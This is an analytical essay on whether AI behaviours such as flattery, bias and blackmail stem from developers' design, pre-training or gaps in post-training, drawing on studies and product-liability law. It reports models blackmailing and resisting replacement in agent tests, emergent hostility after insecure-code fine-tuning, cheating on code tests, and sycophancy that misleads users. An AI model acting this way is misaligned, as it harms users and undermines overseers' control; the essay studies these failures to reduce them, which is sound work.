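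Anyone who had only tried dropping the prompts would have concluded that they made no difference. Dropping them may have had no effect because the teacher's other replies were enough to pass on the habit. The new teacher's replies may also have taught the model not to blackmail, in which case the swap is again a remedy and is weaker evidence about the cause. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pre-training combined with training on example replies, not from reinforcement learning. An investigator who examined only Gemini's reward signals would therefore probably miss the source of most of these properties. Google DeepMind cautions against assuming the same of other model families.

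### Teaching the act and teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious way to stop a model from behaving unethically, which is to train it on examples of ethical behaviour. They generated situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it did not do so. In three tests, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, although the training situations closely resembled the tests.

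They next collected responses to the same kind of situation with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every response, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the opportunity. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

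The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples of an AI resisting temptation itself. The model trained on the advice also scored best overall on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour.

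Records of what training rewarded are an unreliable guide to the disposition that results. One model's training records contained 10,000 refusals, yet the model was not well behaved. Good results on one test can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from that training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

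Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than demonstrating it. The two sets of resisted temptations support this quite well, since the model does the right thing in both, but the longer deliberation may have helped mainly by training the model to notice a temptation. The advice data are harder to interpret because the step that mattered most was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view, which can improve the advice as well as the explanation for it. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

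### Identical examples, different values

Examples can leave open what a model should learn from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this with cheese. They gave two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, different synthetic documents to train on. One set explained certain preferences among cheeses by the value of affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller set of examples.)

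The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ambiguity to test whether models learn the underlying value or only the surface preference.

These two models differ because of the documents they were trained on, since their fine-tuning records are identical and only the documents differed. The fine-tuning conversations about cheese also contributed, because models trained on the documents without those conversations showed the values less strongly. As with Lewontin's example of mortar and bricks, the result can't be divided into fixed shares for each stage.

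Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, self-preservation. They wrote a specification that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents discussing the specification, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations of one question and one answer. In the tests, each model acted as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. The advantage of the documents shrank as the researchers added fine-tuning data, and for Qwen3-32B it had almost disappeared at the largest amount they tried. A developer may therefore be able to get the same result with enough examples alone.

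The researchers also compared ways of writing the specification. Models trained on a specification that contained only rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20% of the time. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers broke the rules into more detailed ones, and to 2% when they instead explained the reasons for each rule at about the same length.

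This method also makes intention easier to establish. Normally an outsider can only guess what the developers wanted when they chose their examples and scores. Here the developers write a specification of what they want and why, and train the model on documents about it. If the model then behaves as the specification describes, and a copy trained on another specification behaves differently, that is strong evidence of design, because it indicates that training made a difference, that it encouraged the behaviour and that the developers intended it.

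### Broad dispositions from narrow examples

At the other extreme, training can produce broad dispositions that nobody specified. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then expressed hostility to people when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training clearly caused the hostility, since the model had not answered like this before, but the examples contained only code, so training never directly rewarded it.

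The effect depends on the prompts as well as the replies. When Betley and colleagues had the user request insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same sort of code did not make the model hostile. A related technique, inoculation prompting, uses this deliberately. Anthropic describes it as telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. It can be used, for example, when the training data shows a model cheating on the tests that check its code. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that the same reply is evidence of an obedient character if the user asked for it and of a malicious one if not.

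Kutasov and colleagues mention in an appendix that training a model on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when an added instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The model presumably has more to learn from good conduct that its instructions discourage.

An investigator therefore needs the prompts as well as the scores. If the tutor's supplier finds gushing praise in the training examples, it should check whether the users had asked for encouragement. If they had, the examples may have taught the tutor mainly to follow instructions.

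Predicting where narrow training will spread would be even more useful. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, drew a prediction from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In that model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how someone reacts to events, what they notice, how they explain what happened and whether they try. For each of six beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites), the researchers had GPT-4o write roughly 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who held that belief. They trained separate versions of ten open models, each on the reactions for one belief.

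The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, choosing among six replies to each of 96 situations, one for each belief. On the kinds of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief 17% of the time on average before training, and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. This kind of comparison is needed to show that the content of the reactions made the difference.

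The training also changed the models' behaviour. The researchers gave three of the models factual questions, which resembled nothing in the training, and let them answer "I don't know". On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version chose that answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. The models did not become hostile. They gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had used, compared with 9 to 17% for models trained in ways known to cause emergent misalignment.

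Wu and colleagues also stated the belief in the prompt, with no training. This reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, and the two exceptions were tasks linked to competence in Qwen3-8B. If an assistant keeps saying it doesn't know, the cause may therefore be its training or a discouraging system prompt, and its answers alone will seldom reveal which.

Training and prompting may still work differently inside the model. Some of the prompts named patterns that the questionnaire measures, so a model could have picked replies that sounded like its prompt. When the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning each reply was to the text that had conveyed the belief, the effect of a persona description on the questionnaire nearly vanished, while the effect of training remained. Someone who controls the prompt can also distinguish the two effects by changing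 it. The trained models kept between 44% and 88% of their shift on the questionnaire when the researchers removed the original system prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt.

### How deep the training goes

Some critics accept that post-training changes behaviour but doubt that it changes much else. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training on human preferences gives models only shallow dispositions. The training leaves unwanted capacities in the model, where they are just harder to reach with ordinary prompts, and it ties responses to particular kinds of input. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably also refuse to explain how to build a missile, but it may not refuse a harmful request of an unfamiliar kind.

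The evidence for the first sense is good. Millière cites findings that such training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, and that a little further fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless examples, can bring the old behaviour back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with those in the original versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge of cybersecurity also appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The refusals are still a product of post-training, but the underlying capacity has a separate origin.

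The second sense goes too far as a general claim about fine-tuning. Training on insecure code made models hostile on unrelated subjects, and training on advice to users changed how a model behaved as an agent. Millière could answer that his claim is narrower. He thinks models cannot notice that two norms conflict and weigh them, as people can when they deliberate. He does not accept written reasoning as evidence of this ability, because he found cases where a model raised a safety concern in its reasoning and ignored it in its answer. The models that learned from explained refusals do appear to weigh such considerations, and their conduct improved. Whether or not this is real deliberation, it made the behaviour carry over to new situations, which is what a developer needs.

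Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This carries some weight because it comes from inside Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate such a failing, and was written seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their successes. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues picked out the techniques that generalised surprisingly well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A claim that training produced a model's good conduct should therefore name the contexts in which it did so, because the claim may hold for chat but not for work with tools.

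### Designed, inherited or left in place

If the gap explanation is right, Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests because of habits from pre-training that post-training had failed to change. Pre-training then made a difference, since a model that had never read about AIs resisting shutdown would presumably have blackmailed less. But it rewarded accurate prediction of text, including stories in which AIs scheme, and did not reward blackmail in any ordinary sense. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted the behaviour, which the company's training was meant to prevent.

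"Inherited" fairly describes where the habit came from, but it can suggest that the habit came from outside the company. Anthropic did its own pre-training, on text it had selected. The word fits better when a business fine-tunes another company's base model.

To say that post-training "left in place" a disposition is to explain it by an omission. Such explanations need some limit, because post-training leaves out almost everything. An omission is relevant when there was reason to expect the training to cover the case. Chat exercises were enough while people used Claude mainly for chat. Once Anthropic offered it as an agent with tools, the lack of exercises with tools became a relevant omission.

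Neither description amounts to design. A developer can still choose to accept a habit, if it knows about the habit, can remove it with reasonable effort and releases the model anyway. The dates of test results and release decisions would be the evidence for that. In this case, Anthropic found the problem in the assessment it ran during the training of Claude 4, but the cause was not clear at first, so knowing about the problem did not mean Anthropic could fix it.

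The tutor's flattery could have a similar history. A base model is trained on the writing of many kind teachers, and the supplier may never have trained it on children's essays. If the model flattered before the supplier trained it, and that training did nothing to reduce the flattery, the supplier is right that nobody trained the tutor to flatter, though the flattery would still have its basis in the weights.

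## Whether an uneven or harmful disposition can still be due to design

Suppose a parent complains that the tutor praised a plainly bad essay, and the supplier replies that the praise must be an accident. A designed feature, the supplier says, would appear everywhere and do its job, but this tutor flatters only some pupils, and the flattery does them no good.

The supplier claims that a tendency due to design does not vary from one setting to another and does no harm. Ordinary products count against the first claim. Airbags, for example, are designed to inflate only in certain crashes, so most never do. The second claim is more plausible, since people usually design things to be useful, but some harmful tendencies result from mistakes in the design.

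### Adaptations that vary or do harm

Biologists have a similar problem with living things, which look designed although nobody designed them. This is only an analogy, but it helps to separate ideas that the supplier treats as the same. Biologists call a trait an adaptation for some effect if it spread because it had that effect in earlier generations. Since this definition concerns the trait's history, a trait can be an adaptation even if some members of the species don't show it or it no longer helps any of them.

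Some water fleas grow protective spines only when they detect chemicals from a predator. Natural selection produced this ability even in fleas that live in safe ponds and never grow the spines. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. This habit is still an adaptation when hotel lights lead the turtles inland, where many die.

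Other traits are by-products. In 1966 the biologist George Williams warned against calling every useful effect an adaptation. A flying fish must return to the water to survive, but it needs no special mechanism for this because gravity brings it down. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar point about the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on such arches has these spaces, though mosaics fit them so well that they can seem designed for that purpose.

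The tutor's flattery could resemble any of these. Training may have rewarded flattery only in some settings, like the fleas' spines. It may have rewarded agreement where users were mostly right, and the habit now does harm where they are wrong, like the turtles' crawl. Or it may have rewarded something else, such as warmth, that also produces flattery.

The word "innate" causes much the same confusion in biology as "built in" does here. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that it combines three ideas: that a trait is hard to change by altering the surroundings (fixity), that the whole species has it (typicality), and that the organism is meant to have it (purpose). People who learn that one of these is true of a trait tend to assume the others. The supplier reasons in reverse, arguing that because the flattery is patchy and useless, it is not built in. But flattery could be typical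 of AI assistants and still be easy to reduce with an instruction and contrary to what their makers wanted.

The comparison with evolution fails in one important respect, because natural selection has no intentions or foresight. AI developers have intentions, often write them down, and can predict some of the effects of their choices. They, at least, can also inspect the rewards used in training. A biologist usually has to infer what selection favoured, but an investigator with the right data can count how often raters preferred a flattering reply.

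### How often raters preferred agreement

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model then predicted the human choices from these labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

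A preference for agreement may be harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They used three collections of human choices: the Anthropic dataset (HH-RLHF), votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. For each collection, they took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

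| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement much more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral one. This fits the turtle example. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. A model trained on those votes would learn to flatter because it was rewarded directly for flattery.

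The overall preferences are weak, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues take as evidence against the simple view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. In its idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

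Suppose every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns Δ more reward than every reply that corrects it. If the model agreed with probability p before training, its new probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(βΔ) · p/(1 − p)

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 59% of the time, which is roughly how often the more agreeable reply won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. Those figures cover all claims, not only false ones. A standard method of turning choices into rewards then gives Δ = ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If the model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, it will do so 26% of the time at β = 1, 61% at β = 5 and 90% at β = 10.

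Real training is more complicated, because replies differ in many ways and other rewards favour accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The reward is also only part of the cause. In the formula, if p is zero, p′ is zero however strong the reward is, so the reward can only amplify agreement that the model already sometimes produces.

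### Uneven rewards and uneven flattery

The table is also relevant to the claim that a designed tendency would not vary. In all three collections, raters favoured agreement more on contested moral questions than on contested factual ones. Finished models show a similar contrast. In the opening section's comparison of praise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised far more on moral reasoning than on chemistry. If raters reward agreement mainly on moral questions, we should expect a model trained on their choices to flatter mainly on those questions.

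The match is only suggestive. Nobody has shown that these collections shaped Claude Sonnet 4.6, and overpraising a user's reasoning differs from agreeing with a claim. Chemistry answers are also easier to check, which could limit flattery regardless of what raters prefer. A developer could test the explanation by training a second model on data that no longer rewards agreement with invalid moral claims. If that model flattered less on moral questions and about as much elsewhere, the uneven rewards would explain the original pattern. The supplier would have a better case if the variation in the tutor's flattery matched nothing in its training.

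Some of the variation comes from the product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a user profile just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona belonged to someone other than the user. Long analytical text on general subjects lowered it slightly, so the length of the added text can't explain the increase.

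An AI tutor that keeps profiles of some pupils might flatter those pupils more than the others. The flattery would be uneven, and the supplier might never have wanted it, but it would still result from the supplier's decision to add profiles.

### Harm to users and success with raters

Whether flattery serves its purpose depends on what that purpose is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports tests of 11 models that newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The forum's judgement may reflect the habits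 of one community, but the results held up when the researchers used other human judges.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the researchers measured how such replies affect people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

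Flattery can therefore harm users and still improve the measures a developer collects, such as ratings and return visits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce it. Their experiments provide evidence about users' preferences, but they did not study developers' decisions or vary any model's training. OpenAI withdrew an update for being too sycophantic even though users had liked it in trials, so a developer can have other incentives, including protecting its reputation.

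A tendency can also be useful in one task and harmful in another without itself changing. The hill-shaped formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with its "ideal band" between the limits l and u, makes this precise. Written out in full, it is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The adjusted slope a′ keeps the chance of success at the edges close to one half even when the band is narrow.

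Their choice between a safe $10 and two gambles has a band from −3 to 1 for risk aversion. With a = 1, we get r = 2 and a′ ≈ 1.65. A system in the middle of the band, at −1, succeeds every time. Its chance of success is 54% at either edge and 4% two units beyond an edge. The researchers also estimated models' leanings with no system prompt. GPT-4o came out at −1.34, where the formula gives a success rate of about 99%, and a small Llama 3.2 model came out at −2.79, where it gives about 63%.

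They did not measure sycophancy, but the model extends to it easily. Suppose an assistant's agreeableness is always 1. Brainstorming might have a band from −1 to 3, since a partner who rejects every idea is as useless as one who never criticises. Checking a proof requires more resistance to the user, so its band might run from −5 to −1. The assistant succeeds at brainstorming every time and at checking proofs 4% of the time. A developer who tested it only on brainstorming would think its agreeableness was well designed.

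The model gives each system a single number for each tendency, so we need the conditional profile to represent an assistant that is agreeable about essays but severe about code. The example still shows that harm in one task is poor evidence that a tendency arose by accident.

### Bias and guessing as results of the training objective

Resnik (2025) goes much further in linking harmful behaviour to design, arguing in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias follows from what these models are. A language model is good, in the technical sense, to the extent that it assigns the right probabilities to human text. To do this well, it has to capture much of what lies behind the text, including people's prejudices.

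Resnik illustrates the problem with three statements about nurses in the United States: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Only the first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and using it to guess who is a nurse is harmless. The third is also statistically true, but someone at a party who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is relying on a stereotype. A model trained on prediction is rewarded for learning all three patterns, and nothing in that reward discourages it from learning the third. When a model picks up such biases, Resnik writes, "it's not a bug, it's what they were meant to do".

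Later training can discourage biased replies, but it usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier state, since the model may otherwise lose what made it useful. Resnik thinks this limits how much bias developers can remove. In Shapira and colleagues' account, the same penalty keeps β low, which limits how much a reward for agreement can increase sycophancy. A stronger penalty would therefore preserve more of the bias from pre-training but reduce the sycophancy that training on raters' preferences adds.

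This argument gives good reason to think that pre-training makes harmful bias likely, but weaker reason to think that bias is inevitable. Resnik says that a model's fair answers have no necessary relationship to its underlying representations, and cites evidence that models which speak well of African Americans can still be prejudiced against their dialect. This shows that fair answers can be misleading, but not that training can never change the underlying representations. The phrase "meant to do" is also ambiguous, because developers meant the models to predict text but did not mean them to stereotype nurses, even if accurate prediction required it.

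In 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave a different kind of explanation for why language models confidently state falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to pre-training, but also argued that common tests keep it going by rewarding guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by saying "I don't know".

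Resnik's argument and the argument about guessing support different claims about origin. Resnik's supports the claim that training made a difference, since a model that had never learned from biased text would presumably lack those biases. It links the biases to reward only indirectly, because the model was rewarded for accurate prediction and acquired the biases along with it. The argument about guessing concerns reward directly, since that scoring gives a lucky guess more credit than an admission of not knowing. Sycophancy falls between the two, because raters rewarded agreement sometimes when it was right and sometimes when it was wrong. None of these arguments shows that a developer wanted the result.

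### What developers intended and what they could foresee

"Design" can mean what the makers intended, or what their process foreseeably produced. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the first sense. It describes models acting as though they had goals of their own, and says this behaviour arises "without anyone having designed it to be there". Yet the post attributes the behaviour to how developers train the models, first to imitate people with goals and then to complete tasks. If that is right, the behaviour is a predictable result of the design even though nobody intended it. LawZero is promoting its own alternative to such models, which gives it a reason to blame the general method rather than particular mistakes.

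The two senses can also diverge when a developer's aim is a good one. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI explained that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, among other things, and that such qualities "can have unintended side effects". Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced such an effect experimentally. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies, and trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Because the values were chosen for this tendency, the result shows only that a kind aim can increase flattery. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

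How far OpenAI could have foreseen the April episode is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues had published their analysis of human preferences 18 months earlier. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but it had no pre-deployment test that specifically tracked it. The company then launched the update largely because users in a small trial liked it, though if people tend to like flattery, their approval could not show that the update was free of it.

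On the other hand, OpenAI's general tests of behaviour had looked good, and earlier research had not shown that optimising for human preferences increases every form of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' fuller account of the mechanism came later, so it cannot count against a decision made in 2025. I think OpenAI probably could not have foreseen how much a reward based on users' ratings would increase flattery, but it could have foreseen that flattery might increase, and that was reason enough to test for it.

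### Design defects and the attribution of blame

Product liability law has long dealt with harmful features that nobody wanted. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect. If every bottle of that model bursts in warm weather, the design is defective, even though the maker never wanted that to happen.

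A model's tendency to flatter users seems to fit the category of design defect better than manufacturing defect, because every copy of the weights has it, just as every bottle made to a bad design has the same flaw. The tendency does resemble a crack in a single bottle in that the makers didn't want it. Courts are still working out how far product liability law applies to chatbots.

Many American courts find a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Neither test requires an intention to harm, so a supplier's claim that it never wanted the system to flatter users would not be a complete defence. A better defence would be that no reasonable alternative existed. Resnik's claim that bias is inevitable could support that defence, although a court might reply that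 some uses call for a different kind of system. For sycophancy, research already offers candidate alternatives. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. Whether this is a reasonable alternative would depend on its cost and on how much useful agreement it removes.

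The intentional sense of design matters more when someone alleges deceit or asks for punishment. A company that knowingly trained a tutor to flatter children so they would keep using it would deserve more blame than one that carelessly trusted its ratings, even if the two tutors behaved identically.

Calling a disposition built in can shift blame from the user to the product, by denying that an odd conversation caused the behaviour. But it can also shift blame from the company to the machine, if people start to treat the system as an independent agent with a bad character. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, under which they could be responsible for the damage they caused. In 2020 it took the opposite view, that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

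Courts have similarly divided over defamatory search results. An English court held that Google was not the publisher, stressing that its software had produced the results with no human input. In the Australian case *Trkulja v Google (No 5)*, the judge held that Google had intended to publish such results because its systems had worked as designed. The cases differed in other ways, including whether Google had received a complaint. But Google had built the software in both, and someone can be responsible for how a process runs even if nobody supervises it.

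The same is true of the tutor. Its flattery may have its basis entirely in the weights, but people chose the training and data that produced those weights. If the school reports the flattery and the supplier keeps selling the tutor unchanged, the supplier can no longer say that it did not foresee the next case.
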